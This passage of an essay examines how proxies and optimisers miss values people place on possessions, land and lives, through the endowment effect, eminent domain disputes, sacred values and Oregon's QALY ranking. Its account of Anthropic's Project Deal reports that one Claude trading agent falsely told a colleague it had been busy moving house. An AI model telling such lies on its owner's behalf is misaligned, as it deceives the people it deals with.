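All of these accounts assume that the student values the mug at some exact amount, even if ownership or confusion shifts that amount. The philosopher Kevin Dorst drops that assumption. He thinks a mug and a sum of money are often *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. The student may be sure that the mug is worth more than $2 and less than $5.50, while there is no fact about whether it is worth more than $4.

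If people can only place an item's value within a range, their buying and selling prices will differ. A sensible person asked for the most they would pay names a figure at the bottom of the range, because they can be sure the item is worth at least that much to them. If asked for the least they would accept, they name a figure at the top. Tokens have an exact cash value, so they have no such range and no price gap. Experienced traders may have narrower ranges because they price things every day. Kahneman and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that the mug and the money are "not strictly commensurate", which they think is necessary but not sufficient for a price gap.

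Dorst also thinks people have good reason not to swap one thing for another that is merely incomparable. Suppose a student trades a mug and a dollar for a chocolate bar, which they consider neither better nor worse. Somebody then offers a mug alone for the chocolate, and that isn't clearly worse either. If the student accepts, they will have made two trades that both seemed acceptable, and they will have the same sort of mug as before and one dollar less.

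One objection is that a series of such trades could just as easily leave the student a dollar richer. That seems right if the offers arrive at random, but less so if they come from somebody trying to make money from the student. A shop with fixed prices poses no such threat. Another objection is that doing nothing is the default. People may keep what they have because a swap takes a decision and they might feel foolish afterwards, and these reasons apply whether they slightly prefer one item or cannot compare the two. An experimenter could test this by announcing that everyone's mug will be swapped for a chocolate bar unless they object. If most people let the swap go ahead, inertia would be a better explanation than incomparability or attachment.

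Incomparability also has trouble explaining the experimental results. About a tenth of Knetsch's students swapped in each direction. If everyone with a definite preference for the other item swapped, and incomparability explains the rest, nearly 80 per cent of the students must have found a mug and a chocolate bar incomparable, which seems high. It also isn't clear why choosers, who didn't own a mug, valued it almost as low as buyers did, instead of somewhere in the middle of the range. Dorst doesn't claim that incomparability explains everything, and it may do more to widen the gap than to create it.

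For the assistant, $4.50 now falls within a range where selling is neither better nor worse than keeping the mug. A single sale wouldn't necessarily harm the student, as it would under loss aversion, but the assistant has no reason to make it. A policy of accepting every trade that isn't definitely worse is dangerous, because a clever trading partner could use it to take the student's money a dollar at a time. A safer policy would also reject any trade that leaves the student with something worse than they had earlier.

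### Cohen on valuing particular things

Mugs are convenient for experiments because one is as good as another. Kahneman and colleagues remark that an owner will not mind selling something if a perfect substitute is readily available for less. A student who can sell their mug for $6 and buy an identical one for $4 will presumably do so. But the ring's owner would probably refuse to exchange it for £500 and an exact copy made by a jeweller.

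The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended refusals of this kind in *Rescuing Conservatism*, a posthumous 2011 essay. He argued that a person can care about the value a thing carries, in which case it makes sense to replace it whenever something more valuable is available, or can care about the thing itself. On his view, someone who would give up a painting for any very slightly better one values only the beauty in it, not that particular painting. People do value particular things, and part of valuing a thing is wanting it to go on existing. So when something good is destroyed to make way for something equally good or better, there is a loss, even if the total amount of value goes up.

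Cohen thought that some things deserve this attitude from everyone, as a great painting might, while others matter only to a particular person because of their history together. His example of the second kind was an eraser he had kept for decades, since he became a lecturer. It was worn and dingy, but he would have hated to lose it, even if someone had replaced it with another worn in exactly the same way.

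He claimed that existing things deserve some extra weight, so a replacement has to be better by more than a trivial amount, and that even a justified replacement involves losing something. He made an exception for injustice, which he thought no one should conserve.

Attachment to a particular object is harder to build into an objective than loss aversion. An assistant could handle loss aversion by doubling the price of whatever people already own. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of amounts, and a family that swaps one keepsake for another of the same quality still has the same amount of keepsakes. The list would need a separate entry for each object that someone cares about in this way, such as a particular ring. The owner could name the things that are not for sale, but would probably forget some.

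The main objection is that what Cohen defends is just status quo bias. If the owner had inherited the copy and a stranger had offered to swap it for the original, the owner would have kept the copy. People who would refuse to swap A for B, and would also have refused to swap B for A, seem to be responding to which one they got first rather than to anything about A or B. An optimiser meant to make them better off might as well ignore that.

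Cohen's defenders can accept the pattern and deny that it is a bias. Most people wouldn't exchange an old friend for a stranger who was slightly kinder and funnier, though they would have been just as loyal to the stranger if they had met the stranger first. Nobody thinks this shows that friendship is a mistake. The shared history matters, and it would have been different. This seems a good reply for the ring and the eraser, but it is much less convincing for a mug that a student has owned for twenty minutes. An assistant that sees only a refusal can't tell whether the owner's history with the object explains it. Offering an exact replacement helps to distinguish the two cases, and so does asking how the owner got the object.

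### Project Deal

Until recently, agents that sold people's belongings without asking were mostly a thought experiment. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company describes a market that it ran for a week in December 2025, in which its Claude models did all the trading for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they would like their agent to behave. The interviews took less than ten minutes. Each agent had $100 to spend. From then on, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and never went back to their humans for approval. (Anthropic adds that it doesn't recommend deploying agents this way in the real world.)

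The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Forty-six per cent said they would pay for a service like this.

It may have gone well partly because the interviews collected sellers' asking prices and the lowest prices they would take, so an agent had at least a rough figure for its owner's willingness to accept and wasn't relying on market prices. The interviews also covered some values besides money. One employee, Mark, said he would be trading with his coworkers and wanted to seem nice, not like a haggler. This probably cost him very little, since Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive bargaining itself. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more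 per item, but mostly because they had started with higher asking prices.

The best-known mistake was a purchase. One agent bought its owner a snowboard, and when he collected it, he found it was identical to one he already had. The agent had in a sense judged his taste correctly, but nobody had told it about the snowboard he owned, and a second one is worth much less to most people than the first. A quick message before the purchase would probably have prevented the mistake.

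Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and falsely claimed that it had been busy moving into a new place. The outing went ahead and seems to have gone well, but some people would object to an agent telling small lies to their colleagues on their behalf, and the number of successful deals doesn't reflect that objection.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals were not carried out. In the real market and one of the others, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a fifth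 of the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Participants barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated deals by the two as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

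Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with weaker agents may lose out without realising it. That may well be right, in which case a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent is serving someone well. It is also possible that the participants cared more about which things they ended up with than about a few dollars, which would make price a poor measure of how well an agent did. With only 28 people, it is hard to say much more.

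Few other studies are comparable. Anthropic notes that recent economic research on bargaining between AI agents has tended to use imaginary items or synthetic databases of goods. It cites two studies from 2025. In one, Zhu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about larger and smaller models. In the other, by Imas, Lee and Misra, people's instructions to their agents made more difference than they did here.

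Project Deal doesn't test what happens to things that people treasure, because the sellers decided what to list. They were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and many of them wanted to clear out their closets. The owner's price for an unwanted object is likely to be below the market price, so almost any sale is an improvement. A harder test would give the agents an inventory of everything in the participants' homes and let the agents decide what to sell. A ten-minute interview would be enough to find out about an unwanted bicycle, but it might easily end before anyone mentioned a ring they treasured.

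## Land and payments that communities refused

Unlike the sellers in Project Deal, a landowner in the path of a new dam usually can't decide whether to sell, because most governments may take land for public use as long as they pay for it. They generally pay market value, so they can treat a landowner roughly as the family's assistant treated the owner of the ring. The land may belong to a whole community, and some communities have refused very large sums for theirs. Some of them treat the land as a *sacred value*, one that people say they will not trade for money or other ordinary goods.

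### Market value as compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Courts normally interpret this as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, even though the owner may not be willing to sell. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court accepted that an owner's "idiosyncratic attachment" to property can give it value that the market price leaves out. It called the loss of that value "part of the burden of common citizenship", which the government doesn't have to pay for.

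The market-value rule is meant to stop owners from holding out for more than their land is worth to them. Suppose a city wants to build a road worth £1.5 million, and needs ten plots of land that would each sell for £100,000. Each owner would accept £120,000, so the road would produce a gain of £300,000. But if the city needs everyone's consent, the last owner to sign can demand nearly all of that gain, and if several owners try this, the road may never get built. A rule that paid whatever owners asked would have the same problem, because nobody can check an owner's claim about what a plot means to them. Under the market-value rule, the city pays £1 million and the owners lose £200,000 between them, but the road gets built.

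Now suppose each owner would really need £160,000. The owners lose £1.6 million worth of land for a road worth £1.5 million, so the city shouldn't build it. But the city still counts the cost as £1 million and goes ahead. Using the market price here underpays the owners and also makes a bad project look like a good one.

Some governments pay more than market value when they take a home. Michigan's constitution requires at least 125 per cent of market value for a home that somebody lives in, and English law adds a home loss payment of 10 per cent, up to a limit. If a home's market value is £100,000, a 25 per cent bonus would be enough for an owner who would sell for £120,000 but not for one who would need £160,000. The government can also still take the land from an owner who wouldn't sell at any price. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972) distinguished *liability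 rules*, under which someone may take a thing if they pay a price set by a court or official, from *property rules*, under which they need the owner's consent. Under a liability rule the owner cannot refuse, so the government doesn't get the evidence that a refusal would have provided.

### The Yavapai and the Orme Dam

The Orme Dam would have stood where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in central Arizona. The federal Bureau of Reclamation wanted it to store water and control floods for the growing city of Phoenix. The dam would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a small Yavapai community. Congress set out the terms in *43 USC 1522*. The government would pay fair market value for the land, let former owners keep using it where this didn't interfere with the project, and add other land to the reservation. In 1976, the Yavapai voted 144 to 57 against selling.

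The sociologist Wendy Espeland, in *The Struggle for Water*, describes three groups in the dispute. The Bureau's older engineers were committed to the dam, its younger employees were committed to "rational choice" decision making, and the Yavapai wanted to stay where they were. To compare the dam with its alternatives, the younger planners divided each plan into its effects, such as flood control, water supply, cost, damage to wildlife and the relocation of the Yavapai. They rated the plans on each effect, asked members of the public how much each effect mattered, and used the answers as weights.

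The table shows how this kind of scoring works, with invented ratings from 0 to 10.

| Effect | Plan with the dam | Plan without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flood control | 9 | 8 |
| Water supply | 9 | 7 |
| Low cost | 7 | 5 |
| Avoiding harm to the Yavapai | 0 | 10 |

If all four effects have equal weight, the plan without the dam scores higher, 7.5 to 6.25. If harm to the Yavapai gets 10 per cent of the weight and the other three effects get 30 per cent each, the dam scores higher, 7.5 to 7. With the other three weighted equally, the plan without the dam scores higher whenever harm to the Yavapai gets more than one-seventh of the weight, or about 14 per cent.

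Scoring of this kind is much better than looking at land prices, because the harm to the Yavapai at least has a row in the table. What it can't record is the view that no amount of flood control would make up for losing the land. As long as flood control has some weight, a weighted sum implies that enough of it would compensate, if the scale went high enough. In Espeland's account, refusing to put a value on the land in this way was part of what it meant to be Yavapai. A Yavapai who gave the planners a weight, however high, would already have conceded the point. (Whether such values can share a scale at all is a separate question.)

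Espeland also found that the struggle transformed all three groups and their values. This is a problem for any method that assumes people's weights are fixed and can simply be measured by a survey. The Yavapai's attachment to the land was much older than the dam proposal, but years of defending the land may well have strengthened that attachment.

In September 1981, a group of Yavapai marched for three days from the reservation to the state capitol in Phoenix. That November, the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, chose a plan without the Orme Dam. The younger planners' method misrepresented what the Yavapai valued, but their comparison probably contributed to the outcome the Yavapai wanted, because it showed that work on other dams could provide much of the same flood control and storage.

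The Yavapai do not seem to have been holding out for a better price. The government withdrew its offer and they got nothing for the land, yet the tribe celebrates the outcome every November at Orme Dam Victory Days, one of the tribe's biggest festivals according to High Country News.

Distrust is a more plausible explanation. The US army had forced the Yavapai out of their homeland in 1875, so they had good reason to doubt promises about relocation. But in 1990 they agreed to a water settlement with the federal government. High Country News reports that it gave the tribe of fewer than 1,000 members 36,000 acre-feet of water a year and a $13 million low-interest loan from the Bureau of Reclamation itself. So they were willing to make deals with the government and accept its money when they didn't have to give up the reservation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the government had recently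 abandoned the dam, which may have made it easier to trust.

### The Black Hills award

The Sioux have refused a larger sum for longer, but their reasons are harder to separate. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set aside a reservation for them that included the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota. Under the treaty, they could give up reservation land only if three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the hills. The U.S. Supreme Court described what followed in its 1980 judgment. A government commission offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, and the Sioux leaders, who knew about the minerals, refused to sell for less than $70 million. Congress then made further food rations conditional on giving up the hills, at a time when many Sioux couldn't hunt because the army had taken their horses and weapons. Only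 about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land in 1877.

The Court held that this was a taking of property, and that the government owed the Sioux the hills' 1877 market value plus interest. Lower courts had put that value at $17.1 million, and the total with interest came to about $106 million. That matches simple interest at 5 per cent, which adds $855,000 a year for 104 years. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.7 billion. So even someone who accepts market value as the right measure still has to choose between simple and compound interest, which can change the total 25-fold.

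The tribes have never taken the money, and the government holds it in trust, where it earns interest. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the amount at more than $600 million by the late 1990s, and *Judge dismisses lawsuit that sought to disburse Black Hills trust* put it at more than $900 million in 2011. Weaver's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* gives more than $2 billion but cites no source. The actual balance is secret. In 2025 a CNN journalist asked the Interior Department to disclose it, and the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected. Nauman's *Black Hills still not for sale* reports speculation at that time that the interest had grown to over $1 billion, which is probably the best guide available.

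The Oglala gave two reasons for keeping the figure secret. They expected that if it were public, companies would bargain harder with the tribes and individuals would use it to press for payments. The second reason suggests that their leaders don't think every member would turn down the money.

When the Oglala president, Frank Star Comes Out, told Nauman, "We will never sell out our holy lands", he seemed to be expressing a sacred value. But the tribes also have a legal reason to refuse the money. In *Different Horse v. Salazar* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota noted that they want to keep their claim to the land itself and believe they would lose that claim by accepting the money. If somebody steals your car and offers you its market price, you might refuse because you want the car back, even if you would have sold it to an honest buyer for the same amount,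 so your refusal doesn't show that the car is priceless to you.

One could separate these reasons by offering the tribes the money on terms that left their land claim intact. If they still refused, the holiness of the land would be the better explanation. The district court saw no way for a court to arrange this, and said that any other solution would have to come from Congress and the tribes. It also noted that the Supreme Court had never considered returning the land. The legal question was how much money the government owed, so no answer could have given the Sioux the land they were asking for.

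The leaders' asking price in 1875 is evidence that the hills were not always beyond price. The judgment doesn't establish whether they seriously meant to sell. If they did, the community became less willing to sell after the government took the land. But they may have named a sum they knew the government would never pay, since $70 million was nearly 12 times its offer.

The Sioux have asked for land rather than a larger payment, so they probably aren't holding out for more money. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley introduced a bill to return the federally owned parts of the Black Hills. Two of the eight tribes in the court case later withdrew their support, and the bill never passed either house of Congress. NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation* describes a new attempt, which Rooney (2026), in *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned*,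 dates back to 2020. The draft legislation leaves out private land and doesn't settle the tribes' treaty claims. In this respect the tribes are bargaining carefully, because they would take part of the land without giving up their claim to the rest.

They have also accepted arrangements that involve neither money nor ownership. According to Native News Online's *Native News Weekly* (2026), representatives of the Great Sioux Nation signed an agreement with the US Forest Service in March to look after the Black Elk Wilderness together. A say in how people treat the land seems to be one of the things the $106 million left out. NDN Collective points to 8,800 active mining claims, which cover about 17 per cent of the hills. The tribes want to protect the area from mining, which money in a trust fund doesn't do.

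### Wolfenschiessen and payment for nuclear waste

The Yavapai and the Sioux turned down money for land they never wanted to give up. In the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, an offer of money seems to have made residents less willing to host a nuclear waste repository that many of them would have accepted without payment.

In the early 1990s, Wolfenschiessen was a leading candidate for a nuclear waste store. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee described their survey of 305 residents of the area in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked whether people would accept the store, and 50.8 per cent said yes. They then asked again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident with a yearly payment, and support fell to 24.6 per cent. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey, of 206 residents, in which payment lowered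 support from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee offered different people between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, and the size of the offer made no difference to whether people accepted. When the researchers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for everyone who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

Their explanation is *motivation crowding-out*, in which a payment weakens people's other reasons for doing something. Suppose a resident puts the harm of living near the waste at 80 and the value of doing their duty as a citizen at 100, and so accepts the store. If a payment worth 50 makes acceptance feel like a business deal rather than a duty, the 100 disappears, and the resident refuses because 50 is less than 80. On these numbers, a payment of 90 would persuade them to accept again, but the survey found no sign of this even at the highest offers. This suggests that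 some residents saw the payment as a bribe and would object to a larger one too.

Payment might also lower support by making the store look dangerous, because people may wonder why anyone would pay so much for something safe. That would be ordinary caution and wouldn't show that a value had been omitted. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only 6 per cent of respondents thought that a higher payment meant a higher risk. People may not notice all their own reasons, but the figure is far too low to account for the drop in support.

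The order of the questions is a more serious weakness. The same people answered first without an offer of payment and then with one, so someone who had just said yes out of public spirit may have wanted to show that they couldn't be bought. Asking each question to a different group would have avoided this.

When Wolfenschiessen voted on the store in 1994, after the developer had offered the village a yearly payment, a majority accepted. A payment to the whole village may feel less like a bribe than a payment to each resident, since the village can spend it on a school or a road. People's survey answers may also have been a poor guide to how they would vote, since answering committed them to nothing.

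Payment doesn't always backfire. In *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised choice experiment and found that people accept nuclear power less readily when it would mean a waste store nearby. They attribute this partly to free-riding, in which people want the benefits of nuclear energy while somebody else lives with the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free-riding. A planner who read only the 1997 study might therefore refuse to compensate people who would have liked the money.

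If payment does backfire, it creates a problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out, because in that model extra money alone never makes anyone worse off. Residents of Wolfenschiessen presumably like money as much as anyone, but the offer also changed what they would be doing by saying yes. An optimiser that responded to every refusal by raising its offer would not discover that change, and might make the refusals firmer.

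### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes three kinds of trade-off. In a *routine trade-off*, people exchange one ordinary good for another, such as money for a mug. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

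Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a boy called Johnny or on other hospital needs. In another, he could save Johnny or a different child, but not both. The experimenters also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

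When the choice was between two children, people thought better of an administrator who took a long time over it. When it was between Johnny and money, long thought counted against him, even if he saved Johnny in the end. The outcome for Johnny was the same either way, so part of what people objected to was that he had weighed a child's life against money at all. A proxy that scores only outcomes leaves this out. (Whether it ought to count is another matter. A hospital that never compares lives with money will probably save fewer lives, because the $1 million might have bought equipment that saved ten other children.)

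In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied sacred values among people in a real conflict, who had a stake in the answer, unlike most readers of hypothetical hospital stories. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They counted someone as having a sacred value if the person said it was never permissible to give up a particular thing, such as part of the land of Israel or the Palestinian right of return, however great the benefit. Forty-six per cent of the settlers met this test.

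Each participant read one version of a peace deal, assigned at random:

| Version | What the deal contained |
|---|---|
| Taboo | Their side gives up something sacred in return for peace |
| Taboo with an incentive | The same, plus a material benefit such as money |
| Tragic | The same as the taboo deal, but the other side also gives up something sacred to it |

On a standard economic view, the material benefit should make the deal more acceptable, or at worst have no effect. Among people with sacred values, it raised anger and support for violence against the deal. In the tragic version, the other side's concession lowered both, although it often brought no material benefit. For example, a settler gains no money or land when Palestinians give up one of their own sacred claims. People without sacred values didn't show this pattern.

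This is stronger evidence than the Swiss survey, since different people read each version and nobody had a previous answer to defend. Simple bargaining is also an unlikely explanation, because a tough negotiator might refuse a better offer but would have no reason to be angrier about it. Distrust is harder to rule out. A symbolic concession could work because it shows that the other side is serious about peace and will probably keep its word, which would matter even to someone with no sacred values. The study also measured feelings, attitudes and predictions about a hypothetical deal, not how many settlers or refugees would have fought a real one.

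If an offer of money makes people angrier, someone who wants an agreement should find out what the other side would regard as recognition of its loss. An apology costs very little money, so an optimiser that measures concessions by their price would assign it almost no value.

### Sacred values that bend

People sometimes make trades that they said they would never make. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, found that people relaxed supposedly absolute values after thinking of counterexamples, and when the harm to the value was small or unlikely. Someone who says that no benefit could justify the extinction of a species may still accept a one-in-a-million risk of it in exchange for a new hospital. This suggests that people who say "never" often mean that they can't currently think of a benefit they would accept.

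Describing a trade differently can have a similar effect. Tetlock reported in 2003 that many opponents of a market in human organs softened their opposition when they heard that it was the only way to save lives, and that society would help poor people to buy organs and prevent them from selling in desperation. In *Paying for kidneys?* (2019), Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis asked a representative sample of Americans about paying donors, varying the number of extra transplants that payment would produce. About 18 per cent would switch to supporting payment if it produced enough transplants, while many others supported or opposed it whatever the number. People especially disliked having patients pay donors directly, because they thought it unfair.

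The economist Alvin Roth calls kidney sales a *repugnant transaction*, one that some people want to make and others want to prevent. His *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) gives many other examples, including the sale of horse meat for people to eat, which California banned. These cases differ from the Black Hills because the buyer and the seller both agree. If welfare is what people reveal by their choices, a kidney sale makes both of them better off, and only other people object. A proxy that counts only the buyer and the seller omits the objectors' values. But whether the proxy should include those values is less clear than in the Black Hills case, since the same argument would have justified letting disapproving neighbours block interracial marriages.

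One solution is a *kidney exchange*, in which two patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Each patient gets a kidney, as in a sale, but no money changes hands. Roth helped design these exchanges, which have met far less opposition than sales.

Whether this flexibility shows that nothing was sacred depends on what changed. If people accept a trade merely because somebody calls the price a "contribution", their objection was probably about appearances, or they weren't paying attention. But a rule that protects poor people from selling organs out of desperation, or a swap without money, changes the trade and its effects, so someone can consistently reject organ sales and accept swaps. They may have cared about exploitation all along and loosely described that concern as a belief that organs are sacred. In that case, their flexibility helps to identify the omitted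 value and makes it easier to respect.

The Sioux reject payment for the Black Hills but have agreed to help manage part of them. Star Comes Out told Nauman that the tribes would be open to "innovative ways" of resolving their claims without selling the land. A planner who took their refusal to sell as a refusal to discuss the land would have missed this.

### What refusals cost other people

A refusal can be sincere and show that a proxy omitted something important, yet still be too burdensome for everyone else to accept. Communities that refuse a dam or a waste store often place a burden on other people, whereas the owner of the ring placed almost none on anyone by wanting to keep it.

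Floods hit Phoenix repeatedly between 1978 and 1980, and in February 1980 they closed nearly all the area's bridges over the Salt River. People who had to cross the river had a reasonable interest in flood control, and they far outnumbered the Yavapai. The Yavapai's case was strong partly because other dams could provide much of the flood control. If the Orme Dam had been the only way to protect the city, their refusal would have been just as good evidence of what the land meant to them, but deciding whether to build the dam would have been much harder.

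Refusing a project can move a burden to another community without removing it, as happened with the Swiss waste store. Wolfenschiessen accepted the store, but voters in its canton, Nidwalden, blocked the project in 1995 and again in 2002. Switzerland later removed the cantons' veto, and in 2022 the organisation responsible for the waste chose a site north of Zurich. The people there have much the same reasons to object as the people of Nidwalden had, but less power to act on them.

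Refusing the Black Hills money does some harm to members of the tribes, and Weaver describes the Sioux as some of the poorest people in the country. If the fund held $1 billion and 100,000 people qualified for a share, each could receive up to $8,000, because federal law reserves at least a fifth of such awards for tribal needs. That would make a real difference to a family that can't afford to heat its home. It is also a small sum for permanently giving up a claim to the land, and future generations of Sioux, who would lose the claim too, have no say in the decision.

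Nineteen members of the tribes sued for their share in *Different Horse v. Salazar*. The district court said it was understandable that they wanted some of the money before they died. But it held that the award belonged to the tribes, not to individual members, and that federal courts couldn't intervene in a disagreement between the members and their own governments. So the refusal attributed to "the Sioux" was a decision by their governments. For at least 19 people, and probably for more who never went to court, that refusal left out something they valued.

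## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments by cost and benefit

A health programme with a fixed budget has to compare treatments, because money it spends on one patient isn't available for another. In 1990 Oregon tried to do this openly, with a formula that ranked treatments by how much health each dollar would buy, but the commission that produced the ranking refused to use it.

### Quality-adjusted life years

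The usual unit for such comparisons is the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. Analysts give each state of health a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death, and multiply the weight by the time a person spends in that state. The weights generally come from surveys in which members of the public judge how good or bad different states would be.

Suppose a woman with a bad hip has a weight of 0.6, and an £8,000 operation would raise it to 0.8 for ten years. She would gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 QALYs, at £4,000 per QALY. A £20,000 cancer drug that gives someone one more year at a weight of 0.5 produces half a QALY, so it costs £40,000 per QALY. A health service that wanted as many QALYs as possible from its budget would pay for the hip operations first.

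### How Oregon made its list

Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In Oregon it covered only people with incomes up to 58 per cent of the federal poverty level. *Priority setting in health care* describes the state's plan to raise the limit to 100 per cent and pay for this by covering only a basic set of treatments. The plan would ration treatments, but Oregon was already rationing care by giving poor people above the 58 per cent limit no Medicaid coverage at all.

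In 1989 the legislature set up a commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of health care purchasers and consumers. DiPrete and Coffman, who were both on the state's staff, describe its work in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. The commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as pneumonia and antibiotics. Good outcome studies were scarce, so it asked hundreds of specialists what would probably happen to patients with and without each treatment. It got cost data from hospitals, other providers and insurance claims. It took the weights from a survey that asked 1,001 Oregonians how much problems such as shortness of breath or hearing loss affect a person's overall health.

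The formula combined these inputs:

cost per QALY = C ÷ (Y × (Q₁ − Q₀))

C is the cost of the treatment and Y is the number of years the benefit lasts. Q₁ is the patient's average quality of life with treatment, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and Q₀ is the same average without treatment. Pairs with a lower cost per QALY rank higher on the list.

*Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), by the physician David Hadorn, gives figures for the most notorious comparison. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the others.

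| | Capping a tooth | Surgery for appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $38.10 | $5,744 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Years of benefit | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs gained | 0.32 | 46.6 |
| Cost per QALY | $119 | $123 |

The appendectomy does about 145 times as much good as the tooth cap but costs about 151 times as much, so the cap ranks slightly higher. For the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could cap 150 teeth and gain 48 QALYs instead of 47, but the patient with appendicitis would probably die.

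DiPrete and Coffman report that very cheap, very effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The list conflicted with the judgment of every member of the commission, doctor or not. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that the commission didn't forward it to the legislature.

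### Hadorn, Eddy and the rule of rescue

The formula reflects that appendicitis is far worse than a damaged tooth, so DiPrete and Coffman are not quite right to conclude that this kind of analysis "cannot address the importance of treating the condition in the first place". But the formula gives serious conditions no extra priority beyond the QALYs at stake, so it treats 150 small benefits to 150 people as a full substitute for one person's life.

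Hadorn argued that the real reason the list failed was that cost-effectiveness conflicts with the *rule of rescue*, people's sense that they must save an endangered life whenever they can. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term in 1986. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach to highly specialised technologies?* reproduces the passage in which he wrote, "We throw a rope to the drowning," and compared artificial hearts and transplant teams to that rope. Jonsen thought the duty had great moral significance but worried that it had grown into a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational". Hadorn thought better data would not have saved the list, because the ranking left out the duty to rescue.

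David Eddy, a physician who worked on medical decision analysis, defended cost-effectiveness analysis in *Oregon's Methods: Did Cost-effectiveness Analysis Fail?* (1991). According to a letter replying to him, *Cost Containment in Oregon*, he blamed errors in the cost data, imprecise definitions of the states of health, and Oregon's misapplication of the method. But he accepted that the list had left out important values, including the rule of rescue. So he and Hadorn disagreed mainly about whether a better analysis could have included those values.

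The figures for the tooth partly support Eddy. A gain of 0.08 for four years equals almost four months of healthy life, and few people would give up four months of life to have a tooth capped. If the true gain was 0.02, the cap would cost $476 per QALY and rank far below the operation.

Errors of this sort are easy to make. Baron and Ubel describe a study in which people rated life with a small, almost painless cyst on one hand, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). The average answer was 92, which implies that 13 such cysts are about as bad as dying. Rough categories can make this worse. *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains such scales with an example that has only three levels of pain, one of which is "mild or moderate." A dull ache would then count the same as pain that keeps someone awake.

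Even with accurate figures, a ranking by cost per QALY can conflict with people's priorities. Baron and Ubel imagine one treatment that costs $100 and gives 0.01 QALYs, and another that costs $10,000 and gives 1 QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they rank equally, but many people would want the treatment with the larger benefit to come first.

At least two things could explain that wish. One is the rule of rescue, or something like it. Baron and Ubel suggest another, that people looking at a list notice the benefit to each patient more than the number of patients the same money would help. They asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments, from wart removal to a liver transplant, with the prices shown. Then they showed each person a ranking based on their own ratings, again with the prices, and invited corrections. Forty-seven people wanted changes, and they tended to move up the treatments that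 cost more and did more good.

This tendency was weak (the average correlation between a treatment's cost and the direction of its move was only 0.11), and it doesn't show which answer people would stand by on reflection. But people may reject a list even when it reflects everything they said they cared about, so the commission's dislike of its own list is weaker evidence of an omitted value than it seems.

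Analysts may also be able to put the rule of rescue into the weights. Someone might say that an illness is halfway between death and full health, but also prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of that illness. This preference implies that curing one person is worth at most a quarter as much as saving a life, so the illness should have a weight of at least 0.75 instead of 0.5. Using such weights would move life-saving treatments, such as those for appendicitis, up the ranking without giving up the formula. But enough capped teeth would still outweigh a life, so this wouldn't satisfy anyone who holds life sacred in the way that the Yavapai held their land.

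### The revised list and the federal objection

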